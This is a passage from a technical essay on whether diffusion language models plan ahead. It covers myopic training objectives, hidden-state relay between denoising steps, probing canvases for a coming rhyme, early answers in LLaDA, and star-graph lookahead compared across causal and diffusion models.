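- When k = i, the term trains a masked position to make its own prediction.
- When k is a different masked position, the term trains it to help with the prediction at i.
- When k is visible, the term trains a position that has no prediction of its own.

On the seven-position canvas in state A, there are 7 terms of the first kind and 42 of the second. With "rabbit" visible, as in states B and C, there are 6 of the first kind, 30 of the second and 6 of the third. The prompt adds more of the third kind in every state. In a causal model with seven positions, 7 terms link a position to its own prediction and 21 link a position to a later one. These counts show where the gradient can flow, but not how large any term is.

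The definition of pre-caching becomes trivial at visible positions. In LLaDA, the state at a visible "rabbit" predicts nothing, so anything training teaches the model to compute there has to be useful elsewhere. Taken literally, the causal definition would count all of it as pre-caching, even a feature that only identifies the word. The same is true of "grab it" in the prompt. Dream is a partial exception because its state at one position predicts the next token. A visible word in Dream therefore has its own loss whenever the next word is masked, so positions have to be grouped by where the model makes each prediction rather than by where the mask is.

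Masked positions are more informative because they have their own predictions. However, the first group can still include computation that passes through other positions. The first position might compute something in layer 5 that the seventh uses in layer 6, and the first might then use the result in layer 7. This round trip counts toward the term with k = i = 1. It can't happen in a causal model, where the first position can't attend to the seventh.

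### A myopic diffusion model

The simplest rule for a myopic version is to treat the state at a masked position as fixed whenever another position attends to it. The rule must also cover visible positions. Otherwise, the loss at "His" could train the seventh position to change a state in the prompt that the first position then uses.

Attention works with three vectors at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value the first position takes in. For masked position i, the myopic version is

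yᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) × [exp(qᵢ·kᵢ) vᵢ + Σ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ over visible j + Σ exp(qᵢ·k̃ⱼ) ṽⱼ over other masked j]

Zᵢ is the sum of all the exponentials, so dividing by it makes the weights add up to one. The keys and values with a tilde equal the ordinary ones, but the gradient can't pass through them into the state they came from. The model can therefore still use every guess on the canvas, but it gets no credit in training for producing a guess that is useful elsewhere on the canvas.

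Wu and colleagues give a similar formula, which omits the causal restriction for simplicity and detaches the states at all other positions. In a diffusion model, this would leave visible positions untrained except through the parameters they share with masked positions. The version above still trains visible positions and removes only the credit between masked positions.

A set of parameters θ̃ is then myopic if no other choice of θ gives a lower average value of

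(1/t) × Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ; h̃), with i running over the masked positions

Here h̃ stands for the masked states that θ̃ produces and other positions attend to. The parameters θ are used for everything else, including the prediction at i. The myopia gap is the lowest loss of any such model minus the lowest loss of any model with the same architecture.

Without shared parameters, the causal definition of myopia can be applied one position at a time. The first position's computation is optimized for its own prediction, the second's is optimized given the first's, and so on to the end. Wu and colleagues' convergence proof for that case follows the same order. In a diffusion model, the first position's best computation depends on the seventh's and the seventh's depends on the first's, so neither can be determined before the other. Myopia becomes a fixed point where each position's computation is the best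 for its own prediction given all the others, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

There may be more than one myopic model. Suppose the sixth and seventh positions both need the sound of "grab it", and each could use its capacity better if the other computed that sound. Either position could compute it for both, and in neither case could a position lower its own loss by changing its behavior alone. The two resulting models could have different losses. The definition uses the one with the lower loss, but training might find the other.

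Shared parameters make this less of a problem in practice, because both positions run the same network. Wu and colleagues' proof for shared parameters doesn't rely on the order of the positions, so it applies here too when its conditions hold. It requires strong convexity and, roughly, that predictions depend more on the computation at the current position than on the computation at other positions. The second condition seems less likely to hold on a canvas with hundreds of masked positions.

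### Nothing flows back between denoising steps

So far, all the credit assignment happens within a single forward pass. Generating text takes several passes, and a model might compute something in the step that commits "His" for use in the step that commits "rabbit". Ordinary training does not directly train it to do this.

Each training example is a single forward pass, and the next example uses new text and a new mask. We can treat the two steps that commit "His" and "rabbit" as having separate copies of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, with losses L₁ and L₂. Standard training includes ∇θ₁L₁ and ∇θ₂L₂ but never ∇θ₁L₂, because no second step follows the first during training. Even if one did, it would not receive features stored in the first step's hidden states.

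The model trained on heavily masked texts, with a loss at every masked position, so it learned to predict the seventh position in the first step. An early trace of "rabbit" can therefore be explained without referring to later steps.

Reinforcement learning on finished answers can change part of this, as it can for causal models. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that this training should cover the choice of positions as well as tokens, and gives an example with two masked positions where a gradient that covers only the choice of token misses a change that would increase the reward. A model trained on both choices could learn to commit a position early because of what that makes possible later, but it would still have to pass on any preparation through the tokens it commits.

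### Training a model to pass something on

Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models*, add the missing channel. They call the loss of hidden states between steps a "hard reset". Their method, Relay, takes the final hidden state at every position, rescales it and adds it to the input at the same position in the next step:

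hₛ₊₁ = f(Emb(xₛ) + R(hₛ))

Here xₛ is the canvas at step s, Emb turns its tokens into vectors, R rescales the previous states, and f is the network. At the first step, the previous states are zero.

Training starts from a fully masked canvas. The model's confidence determines which positions to fill, but training fills them with the correct tokens, so the model doesn't have to recover from its own mistakes. The gradient flows back through two consecutive steps, which adds ∇θ₁L₂ to the two terms of standard training and so trains the first step to produce a hidden state that helps the second.

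Rozonover and colleagues also trained a version that passes the states on but stops the gradient between steps. Later steps can use the earlier states, but training doesn't adjust earlier steps to make those states more useful later. This version serves as a myopic comparison across steps, although they don't present it that way. A third version, Rollout, follows the same sequence of canvases but passes on only tokens.

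They tested four-layer models with about 7 million parameters on 2,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, with three runs of each version. The two columns differ in whether the model uses the same weights to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens.

| Version | What passes between steps | Accuracy, same weights | Accuracy, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion training | Tokens | 20.3% | 18.6% |
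| Rollout | Tokens | 38.7% | 35.6% |
| Relay with the gradient stopped | Tokens and hidden states | 58.4% | 59.5% |
| Relay | Tokens and hidden states, with credit for earlier steps | 62.7% | 62.1% |

Most of the improvement came from passing the states on. The stopped-gradient version achieved 82% of the gain from Rollout to full Relay with shared weights, and 90% with separate weights. The rest came from training earlier steps to help later ones. The pattern in GPT-2 is similar, though the tasks and measures are very different.

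The remaining 3 to 4 points are about as large as the variation between runs, so their exact size is uncertain. The difference was 2 to 6 points on puzzles that people can solve by deduction alone, without guessing. On those puzzles, full Relay filled more cells per step and ended with no repeated digits 74.8% of the time, compared with 70.7% when the gradient was stopped. So training through the relay seems to help the model keep cells consistent when it fills several at once.

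Extending the gradient to three or four steps didn't help. Accuracy on a larger set of puzzles was 64.8% with two steps, 64.4% with three and 63.6% with four. This may mean preparing one step ahead is enough for Sudoku. But training also became less stable, and one of the six four-step runs failed, so these results aren't strong evidence against longer preparation.

Rozonover and colleagues then briefly continued training Fast-dLLM v2, a diffusion model with 1.5 billion parameters, on code and mathematics. They tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems.

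| Version | HumanEval | MBPP | Forward passes per problem, HumanEval / MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.4% | 43.9% | 131 / 85 |
| Rollout | 42.7% | 46.6% | 118 / 77 |
| Relay with the gradient stopped | 38.4% | 43.1% | 104 / 80 |
| Relay | 42.1% | 46.6% | 88 / 79 |

Relay beat ordinary fine-tuning and needed 32% fewer forward passes on HumanEval. It was no more accurate than Rollout on either test, so its advantage over Rollout was mainly speed, and only on HumanEval. The comparison with the stopped gradient came out quite differently than it did on Sudoku. Passing on untrained states lowered accuracy relative to Rollout, and training through them recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. On HumanEval, that recovery amounts to about six of the 164 problems.

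Fast-dLLM v2 also writes in blocks, and the relay operates only inside the current block, so this does not test preparation across a whole canvas. Neither experiment shows what the relayed states represent. They could contain a guess at a later word, a record of which constraints the model has checked, or something harder to describe. Rozonover and colleagues leave probing and steering these states to future work.

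### The missing experiment

No one seems to have run the corresponding test within a step, which would mean training a diffusion model with attention intact but no credit passing between masked positions. The test would need at least a standard model, a myopic one and He and colleagues' semi-independent one, all with the same size, data and number of training steps. Sudoku and Zebra would be sensible tasks to start with, because attention between masked positions clearly matters in both.

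The models should predict the same masked texts, so that differences in filling order can't affect the result. Loss per masked position is a better measure than the share of puzzles solved, since small errors add up over a whole puzzle. The semi-independent model would also need to keep visible positions from attending to masked ones, as He and colleagues' version does, or some information would still pass between masked positions through the visible ones.

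If the myopic model did about as well as the standard one, latent tokens would help only as a by-product of predicting their own words. Joint prediction would still be useful, and a guess at "rabbit" could still influence "His", but we would have no reason to think that the seventh position computes anything specifically to help predict the first. The result with a loss only on the next token makes this outcome fairly plausible.

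If the myopic model did no better than the semi-independent one, latent tokens would be useful only when training rewards them for helping other positions. This would be the closest thing to pre-caching within a denoising step. A result in between would show how much of the benefit depends on that reward. If the myopic model did clearly worse, the cause would more likely be a training failure, because the myopic model could in principle match the semi-independent one by ignoring the other masked positions.

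There could be a lot of preparation even if the gap is small, as in a causal model. A further test, the counterpart of the local myopia bonus, would be to freeze the masked states of a trained standard model and train a second set of parameters to make each prediction from them. If the second set predicted "rabbit" much better than the standard model did, the standard model would be trading accuracy at the seventh position for accuracy in the rest of the line.

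## When a probe finds the later text but not a plan

Suppose a probe at "His" recovers "rabbit" before the model has written it. This isn't enough to show planning on most accounts, because the probe doesn't show why the model computed the information, whether that information affects the words in between, or whether the model considered other endings. The joint-prediction account has weaker requirements, because a guess at one masked position is already part of a plan if other positions can use it.

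Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) apply an even looser standard to causal models in *PARASCOPES*. They count a model as planning a paragraph if a decoder can recover the paragraph's content from the model's activations before the model writes it. Almost everything on a diffusion canvas would meet this standard, because one can read a whole provisional line from the model before it has committed anything.

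### Four ways to find "rabbit" on a canvas

Whether a successful probe is interesting depends on where it reads and what is visible at the time.

| Why the probe succeeds | Example from the couplet | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The word is visible | "rabbit" stands at the end of the line, and the probe reads the first position | Attention can copy a word along the line |
| The position has to output the word | All seven positions are masked, and the probe reads the seventh | The model makes the prediction that its training rewards |
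| The visible text gives the word away | The canvas shows "His hunger was like a starving □", and the probe reads "hunger" | A competent reader would guess the same word |
| The activation makes the word easier to read than the visible text does | All seven positions are masked, and a probe at the first beats a similar probe that gets only the prompt | The network has done some of the work of finding the word |

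Only the last row shows a possible case of planning. The other rows show trivial presence, where the probe finds "rabbit" only because the word is visible or because the model can predict it from what is visible.

Which row applies can depend on the model, since in Dream the sixth position has to output the seventh word. Even when the later text is trivially present, the model may still be planning, because its guess at "rabbit" may influence "His".

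### What activations cannot add

A standard diffusion model computes its activations from the prompt and the canvas, and nothing in the forward pass is random. Write C for everything visible, h for an activation and W for the word that ends up in the seventh position. Once C is fixed, h can take only one value, so it can't vary with W:

I(W; h | C) = 0, and therefore I(W; h) ≤ I(W; C)

I again denotes mutual information. The activations of a network with known weights therefore contain no information about the eventual word beyond what the visible canvas contains.

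The limit is easier to see when the sampler always commits the top prediction, because the prompt and the empty canvas then determine the entire line before the network runs. Working out the line still takes computation, just as a chess position determines whether White can force mate, although a player may need an hour to see it. Activations can make the line easier to read, as they did for the linear probe in the sine task.

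The same limit applies to causal models. The states at "His" depend only on the prompt and the word "His", so they can't contain more information about "rabbit" than that text does. Models that pass hidden states between denoising steps are only a partial exception. Their activations can depend on earlier canvases and the order in which the canvas was filled, so C has to include that history.

It follows that there is no sharp line between a word that the visible text gives away and one that the activations make easier to read. A strong enough reader with a copy of LLaDA could run it and obtain the same activations. A study therefore has to settle on one kind of reader and measure

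gain = accuracy with the activation − accuracy with the visible tokens alone

The gain depends on the reader. A simple classifier may gain a lot from an activation where a large language model gains nothing.

### Reading the next paragraph from a causal model

Pochinkov and colleagues' results show how much the comparison matters. They took the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the blank line between two paragraphs and tried to recover the paragraph that followed. For one decoder, they inserted the states into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and had it generate text. For the other, they used a linear map to convert the states into a vector, from which a separate network generated text. They scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph the model had originally written.

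| What the decoder receives | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| An empty prompt | 0.20 |
| States at the blank line, in an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| States at the blank line, through a linear map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

By this measure, the states at the blank line are about as useful as five tokens of the real paragraph. That is a fair amount for one position, but the preceding text allowed a much better reconstruction. The decoders recovered topics better than details. With the linear map, 76% of results were at least in a related subject area, but only 3% shared supporting facts with the original.

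At the blank line, the model gathers a rough summary of what comes next. The experiment doesn't show that this summary is more than a digest of the prompt, and Pochinkov and colleagues leave open whether the model relies on it. They also warn that a powerful probe may infer a plan that isn't there.

Their Gemma 2 9B result is the most useful for separating how easily a decoder can read the next topic from how much information about it is present. Across 20 pairs of topics, text decoded from tokens just before the blank line had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 just after it. The visible text hardly changes from one token to the next, so the jump at the blank line must mostly reflect how easily the decoder can read the topic there. The model seems to make the next topic available when it needs it rather than a paragraph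 in advance.

### Two blanks that have to match

A probe can find a clear favorite even when nothing has chosen it. Suppose the canvas shows "Once a □, always a □", and the same word has to fill both blanks. At each blank, the model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.6 and "habit" 0.4. If the sampler fills both blanks in one step, it draws each word independently, and the possible results are:

- "rabbit" twice, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
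- "habit" twice, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- one of each, with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

Nearly half the time, the line comes out as nonsense such as "Once a rabbit, always a habit". Yet a probe could read "rabbit" as the most likely word at both blanks, and perhaps at every other position too. The canvas and activations are the same in every run, so the probe would read "rabbit" just as clearly in runs that are about to produce "habit". For this canvas, no probe can predict the word at either blank with more than 60% accuracy, which is the accuracy of always guessing "rabbit".

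Training discourages the network from settling on one word internally. Suppose 60% of such texts use "rabbit" and 40% use another word. The average loss at each blank is 0.67 if the model predicts those proportions, but 1.85 if it puts 99% on "rabbit". Training therefore favors predicting both words in proportion and leaving the choice to the sampler. When the sampler fills one blank at a time, its first draw selects the word, which the network then receives as input and can match in the remaining blanks.

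A sampler that always takes the top prediction would fill both blanks with "rabbit" in a single step. The result would look coordinated, but the words would match only because "rabbit" was the top prediction at both positions.

### Probing LLaDA and Dream

The few studies that probe diffusion models mostly use the probes to predict either something about the token at the probed position or whether the answer will be right. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) masked 40% of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages and had LLaDA restore them in 32 steps. Lu then used linear probes to predict the original token from the final hidden state at each masked position. The probes were right 13.4% of the time at the first step and 15.5% at the last, compared with 3.76% for always guessing the most common token. Accuracy for part of speech rose from 57.9%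 to 60.2%.

Lu advises comparing the part-of-speech probe with the token probe only by rank. The part-of-speech probe has only a handful of possible answers, while the token probe had about 3,400, and a third of the tokens in the test never appeared in the token probe's training data. The results therefore don't show that the model settles the kind of word before the word itself.

These probes also read positions where the model has to output the same tokens the probes are trying to predict, and the model does this far better than the probes did. In one run, tokens for which the model's first guess never changed were correct 62% of the time. The model's output layer gets that guess from the final hidden state with only a linear map. The probes' low accuracy therefore reflects how Lu trained them more than what the states contain, and a similar failure at "His" wouldn't show that "rabbit"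 was absent.

A probe's target also matters. Lu's probes predict the token in the original passage, but a plan would concern the token the model goes on to write, even if it is a bad one.

Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether LLaDA's or Dream's finished output would be correct. They recorded hidden states at seven of the 128 denoising steps and averaged them over large regions of the canvas. Their score is the chance that the probe ranks a random correct output above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

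| Task | First step | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data in JSON format | 0.78–0.80 | About 0.04 higher |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Python programs (MBPP) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

The probes' scores at the first step probably reflect how hard the question is rather than a solution the models have already found, since Chiu and Liu got similar scores on most tasks from a causal model given only the prompt. They also used a probe to score five runs of each JSON problem after one step and continued only the most promising run, but accuracy didn't improve. No probe could have told the runs apart at the first step, because they all start from the same canvas and have the same activations. One step later, they differ by only about two committed tokens.

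The rise during denoising is harder to interpret because the canvas is also filling with text. Halfway through a GSM8K solution, a careful reader may be able to see that the model has added two numbers it should have multiplied. Chiu and Liu argue that diffusion models gain information about correctness in a way that a causal model's single pass does not. But a causal model halfway through its own answer would be a fairer comparison than one that has read only the question.

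Chiu and Liu checked simpler explanations. Comparing outputs of similar length lowered the scores by at most 0.09, and the probes beat a classifier based on length and other surface features in seven of eight settings. Neither check would show whether a probe was detecting an arithmetic mistake already visible on the canvas. Chiu and Liu also acknowledge that they can't separate diffusion from repeated refinement in general.

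### Answers that appear early

In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that a diffusion model can have an answer long before it finishes writing. They ran LLaDA on GSM8K with 256 positions and, for runs that ended with the correct answer, recorded when the model's top predictions first matched it.

| How the sampler fills the canvas | Right answer within a quarter of the steps | Right answer within half |
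|---|---|---|
| Most confident first, in blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" added to mark the place | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order over the whole canvas | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 97% comes from random order, which LLaDA's users would not normally choose. Random order itself also makes early answers more likely. If the answer is a single token, the sampler commits it during the first half of the steps about half the time, and the model can't change it afterward. A run with a wrong early answer therefore fails and is excluded from the count, while a run with a right one counts as an early success. This can't explain the whole result, because only about a quarter of such answers would be in place after a quarter of the steps. But by then the sampler has also committed other tokens, and some of those may belong to the calculation.

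Adding "Answer:" made a large difference even though it contains no information about the solution. Much of the apparent delay may therefore have come from uncertainty about where the answer would go. A probe applied at one fixed position would have missed the answer for the same reason.

An early answer could be a plan that the model writes its reasoning to reach, or it could be the result of a computation the network has already finished, in which case the remaining text doesn't affect it. Li and colleagues found that answer tokens changed less often than the reasoning around them and settled earlier. Their method, Prophet, stops when the top prediction for the answer leads the second by a large enough margin, then fills every remaining position at once. On GSM8K it used about 160 steps instead of 256, and its accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for the full run.

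These results suggest that the model has finished computing the answer, at least by the time Prophet stops, because the remaining decoding steps contribute little to it. They don't show whether the answer influences the reasoning. Prophet would work equally well whether or not LLaDA chose its intermediate reasoning steps to reach a "42" that was already in place. To find out, one would have to change the 42 and see whether those reasoning steps changed.

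Prophet's speedup was only 1.2 times on HumanEval, where the output is a whole program, compared with 1.63 times on GSM8K. No single token in a program contains the solution, and a couplet is more like a program in that respect.

### Answers that vanish

LLaDA can drop a correct answer that it has predicted but not yet committed. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, decoded the model's provisional answer at every step and compared it with the final one. On GSM8K with 128 positions, 68.5% of final answers were correct, but the model had the correct answer at some step in 80.5% of cases. In one example, it predicted the correct answer, 25, at step 55 and ended with 2 at step 64.

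A model that keeps changing its guess has up to 64 chances to be right once, which could explain the lost 12 points without any abandoned plans. The gap also shrank to about 2 points with 512 positions, so it isn't a fixed property of how the model solves these problems.

Wang and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers by voting across steps. Weighting every step equally should have helped if the right answer had usually held for most of a run, but accuracy fell slightly, to 68.0%. Giving later steps much more weight raised it to 70.1%. Voting therefore recovered less than 2 of the 12 points, which suggests that most of the lost answers appeared only briefly or too early to outweigh later ones.

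Leela also dropped winning moves, but patching showed that the winning line still affected the network's choice. Wang and colleagues report no comparable test, so we don't know whether an answer that LLaDA later dropped influenced the text it wrote while that answer was its top prediction.

### Nearby text has more influence

A model that can attend to the whole canvas may still use some parts more than others. *Masks Can Be Distracting*, which also found that extra masks can hurt LLaDA, tested how much the position of useful text matters. Each prompt contained 50 solved multiple-choice questions. Ten illustrated the rule the model needed, such as picking the adjective from three words, and the other 40 followed an unrelated rule about numbers. A final question had a single masked position for its answer.

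LLaDA and Dream were both most accurate when the ten useful examples were right next to that question, and accuracy fell as the examples moved away. When the researchers moved the question within the prompt, the best place for the examples moved with it. Dream did better with examples to the left of the mask, perhaps because it started as a causal model.

*Masks Can Be Distracting* suggests that the training loss causes this preference, because it gives each missing token more weight when few are missing, and neighboring words are then usually enough to predict it. That may not explain much, since the extra weight only offsets the smaller number of missing tokens, so lightly and heavily masked texts contribute about equally over training.

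Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *Skip to the Good Part*, compared hidden states at successive positions and layers. In LLaDA, the states changed smoothly from token to token until the later layers, while in Dream they changed sharply with each token throughout, much as in Qwen2.5. These results don't necessarily contradict the preference for nearby text, because similar states can still lead to predictions that depend mostly on neighboring words. Goel and colleagues also measured how similar the states were, rather than what they contain.

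A general preference for nearby text may matter little in a seven-word line, since even the far end of the line is close compared with the length of 50 worked examples. In longer texts, this preference could explain why a probe does worse far from the goal token, so a decline with distance doesn't by itself measure how far ahead the model plans.

### Controls for a canvas probe

No one seems to have probed a diffusion model for a coming rhyme. The experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could give LLaDA several thousand first lines, each with an empty seven-position canvas, and record the hidden states at the first position before the model commits any tokens. They could then let the model write each line and train a probe on those states to predict the last word it wrote. The study would need several controls for the result to mean much.

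- Exclude every canvas on which the goal token is visible, and every prompt that contains it. With an empty canvas only the prompt needs checking. At later steps, the rule leaves only lines in which the model fills in its rhyme late, which may not be typical of its writing.
- Train a baseline on the visible tokens alone, with the same lines and the same target words. It should be a classifier of the same kind as the probe, and a strong language model is worth adding as a second baseline. Because both learn from LLaDA's own lines, they can pick up a fondness for "rabbit" over "habit" that an outside reader wouldn't expect.
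- Shuffle the labels, so that each line is paired with another line's last word, and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Chiu and Liu's shuffled probes scored between 0.53 and 0.58 instead of 0.5, because picking the best of many layers and regions rewards luck.
- Compare positions and steps. The seventh position shows how well a probe can do where the model has to output the word. If the second and third positions reveal "rabbit" as clearly as the first, the information is probably spread over the whole canvas and has no special connection with choosing "His".

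Shuffled labels can't detect trivial presence, because shuffling breaks the last word's link to the visible text as well as its link to the activations. A probe that only predicts the last word from the visible "grab it" would succeed on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones, just like a probe that had found a plan. Only the baseline on visible tokens can distinguish the two.

Comparisons across steps also need care. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) probes LLaDA-1.5 and Dream for a signal of how far denoising has progressed, measured by the share of positions already filled. If rhymes such as "rabbit" tend to come late, a probe trained on all steps together could use that signal to predict them. Training a separate probe for each step avoids this. Zhong and colleagues found that hidden states barely change between consecutive steps, so all the steps from one line should go into either the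 training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe will be tested on near copies of its training data.

If the probe at the first position still beats the visible-token baseline after all this, then LLaDA has made the coming rhyme easier to read where it is about to write "His". That would be a reason to test whether this information affects the line, but it wouldn't be evidence that it does. In Ma and Rui's largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the rhyme was readable at the line break, but patching the line break had almost no effect.

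## Does writing the end first count as planning?

A diffusion model can write "rabbit" at the end of a line before it writes "His" at the start, then choose the other words to suit the ending. A causal model can prepare for an ending only in its hidden states. Writing the ending first looks like planning, but it may also let the model avoid planning, because the model no longer has to anticipate an ending that is already on the canvas. Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle about paths through a graph, where we can say exactly how hard each choice is.

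### The star-graph task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the puzzle. Several arms of equal length lead out from a center, and the model has to write the path from the center to the end of one of them. A star with three arms might look like this:

```
    ┌→ F → K → P
C ──┼→ H → B → T
    └→ M → D → S
```

The prompt lists the connections in random order (B→T, C→M, K→P and so on) and names the start, C, and the target, T. The correct answer is C H B T. Every example uses new random node names, so memorizing paths doesn't help.

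If the model writes forward, the hard choice comes first. After C, it can continue with F, H or M, and the connections from C don't show which is right. To choose correctly, the model has to link several connections to work out that H, B and T are on the same arm. Once it has written H, it only has to look up which node comes next.

If the model writes backward, each step takes a single lookup and involves no hard choice. The only connection that ends in T starts at B, and the only one that ends in B starts at H.

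Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several causal models on 200,000 examples, and all of them chose the arm with about chance accuracy. They blame next-token training, in which the model sees the correct earlier nodes. The model soon learns to predict B from H and T from B by lookup, so it learns nothing about tracing an arm from those predictions. Only predicting H requires tracing the arm, and one token per example may not be enough to learn how. The same models learned the task easily when they had to write the path in reverse.

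Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the whole path during training, so the model had to predict every node from the prompt alone. This worked only on some of the easier graphs. In one successful case, the model first learned to predict the nodes nearest the target.

### What later work corrected

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that next-token training would also fail on other tasks that require looking ahead, such as writing stories. Later work on the star graph has narrowed that claim. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, proved that a causal transformer can represent a solution, although the purely causal models in those experiments still didn't learn one when the connections were shuffled. Some models that read the prompt with bidirectional attention and wrote the answer from left to right did learn one. They needed training batches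 that repeated the same graph with different targets, from which they could learn that the answer depends on the target.

Purely causal models succeeded a year later. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several small changes to training that made the task learnable, though they worked less well on larger graphs. One was to hide some of the earlier nodes. This breaks a hard problem into easier ones, because a model that has to predict B without seeing H must work back one step from T, which it must also do first to find H.

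Masked diffusion training hides tokens at random in every example, so it includes these easier problems automatically. This could help a diffusion model learn the task whatever order it writes in.

### Matched causal and diffusion models

Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*. They trained causal and diffusion models with the same 12-layer transformer and about 21.5 million parameters. Both learned to predict the list of connections as well as the path. The causal models failed to converge without this extra training signal.

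The researchers generated new examples throughout training and counted how many each model needed. A run succeeded when the model got more than 95% of paths entirely right on ten checks in a row. They stopped any run that hadn't succeeded after 50 million examples.

Contrary to the original claim, causal models could learn the task in most settings. But the number of examples they needed rose steeply as the graphs grew, and some runs reached the cap. The number diffusion models needed grew much more slowly. Trainin and colleagues call the difference exponential, although a run that reaches the cap gives only a lower limit on the number of examples it would have needed. Larger models of both kinds learned faster, but the gap between the two kinds remained.

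When the diffusion models wrote one token per step, they filled the path from the target back toward the center. In the example above, such a model would write B before H. By the time it reached the junction, the correct arm was already on the canvas.

Trainin and colleagues then changed the task in three ways to see whether this order explained the gap.

| Variant | What the model has to write in the example | What the change removes |
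|---|---|---|
| Reversed path | T B H C | The causal model's hard first choice |
| Junction only | H | The diffusion model's opportunity to write B first |
| Hinted path | C H B T, with C and H given in the prompt | The choice between arms |

In all three variants, the two kinds of model needed about the same amount of data. The diffusion models therefore had no general advantage at learning graphs. They did better on the original task because they could turn it into a series of lookups, while the causal models had to solve the junction first.

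The training curves fit this explanation. The causal models' accuracy jumped twice, with a long plateau in between, and the first jump came at the same time as the diffusion models' only jump. Trainin and colleagues suggest that at this point both kinds of model learn to look up single connections, which is all the diffusion model needs.

A "two-sided star" has junctions near both the start and the target, but the path has to pass through a known node in the middle. The route from that node is unambiguous in either direction. A diffusion model trained on this task started at the middle and worked outward both ways, so the diffusion models were not simply following a habit of writing backward.

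Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models found an efficient shortcut and didn't learn to look ahead. Another comparison suggests the shortcut may also be hard to learn reliably. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report an advantage for diffusion on star graphs too, but found training with ordinary random masking unstable.

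### A map of the graph

Trainin and colleagues also measured how well the models' hidden states for the nodes listed in the prompt clustered by distance from the center. The causal model's states contained considerably more information about distance. The diffusion model's states scored low in every layer and continued to cluster by node name. The researchers infer that the causal model builds a map of the whole graph, while the diffusion model mostly matches names from one connection to the next.

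This is weaker evidence about the choice between arms than it may seem. F, H and M are all one step from C, so their distance from the center doesn't show which of them leads to T. A more direct test would probe the diffusion model, before it has committed B, for whether H and T are on the same arm. Clustering can also miss information that a probe would find. In the first layer, the diffusion model's states, unlike the causal model's, were neatly ordered by distance within each cluster of the same name.

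A further test suggests that the finished diffusion model had learned to look ahead a little. The researchers made it commit several tokens per step on a graph with two arms and paths of 20 nodes. When a model commits two unknown nodes at once, it can't use one from the canvas to find the other, so it has to trace at least two connections in a single forward pass.

| Tokens committed per step | Average accuracy per position |
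|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% |
| 2 | 99.57% |
| 4 | 75.55% |
| 8 | 35.55% |

The model handled two tokens at a time almost perfectly, but not four or eight. Trainin and colleagues acknowledge that the model must have learned some look-ahead, but they call it fragile.

### Working back from the goal

Researchers disagree about whether the backward solution counts as planning. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) contrasts the two solutions to the star graph. A model can "plan" by searching the arms and backtracking, or it can follow the only path back from the goal, which is much simpler. Bachmann and Nagarajan likewise say that a model needs no planning when it writes the path in reverse.

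However, working back from a goal is a standard technique in classical planning. A program that has to get a parcel to an airport can start from the parcel's arrival, find an action that could bring it about, work out what must be true before that action, and repeat until it reaches the present situation. People choose this direction when fewer options lead into the goal than lead out of the start. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent extended its routes both backward from targets and forward from boxes. On this view, a diffusion model that starts from T has found a good plan for a problem that is easy to solve backward.

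Trainin and colleagues could reply that backward search normally involves choices. Several actions might bring the parcel to the airport, and the program has to find one that is possible from where the parcel is now. In the star graph, only one node leads to T and only one leads to B, so the model never has to consider an alternative.

Which side is right depends on what we judge.

| Judge planning by | Diffusion model writing the whole path | Causal model that has learned the task |
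|---|---|---|
| The result | It reaches the target | It reaches the target, after more training |
| The order | It writes the goal before the steps that lead there | It writes the goal last, though it may work back from it internally |
| The difficulty of the choice | Each step is a lookup | It has to choose an arm using connections several steps away |

Reaching the target isn't enough to show planning, since a model could do so by memorizing paths or, in an easier task, by following a simple rule. The order of writing matters more, because a target written first can shape the steps that lead to it. If we change the target from T to S, the model should write D and M instead of B and H. This counts as planning if planning means that a goal shapes the words before it, but not if planning requires a search among alternatives.

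The difficulty of the choice matters most when predicting what a model can do on a new problem. A model that relies on an easy direction may fail when there isn't one. Trainin and colleagues say they don't know whether diffusion models would keep their advantage if the path were equally ambiguous from every starting point.

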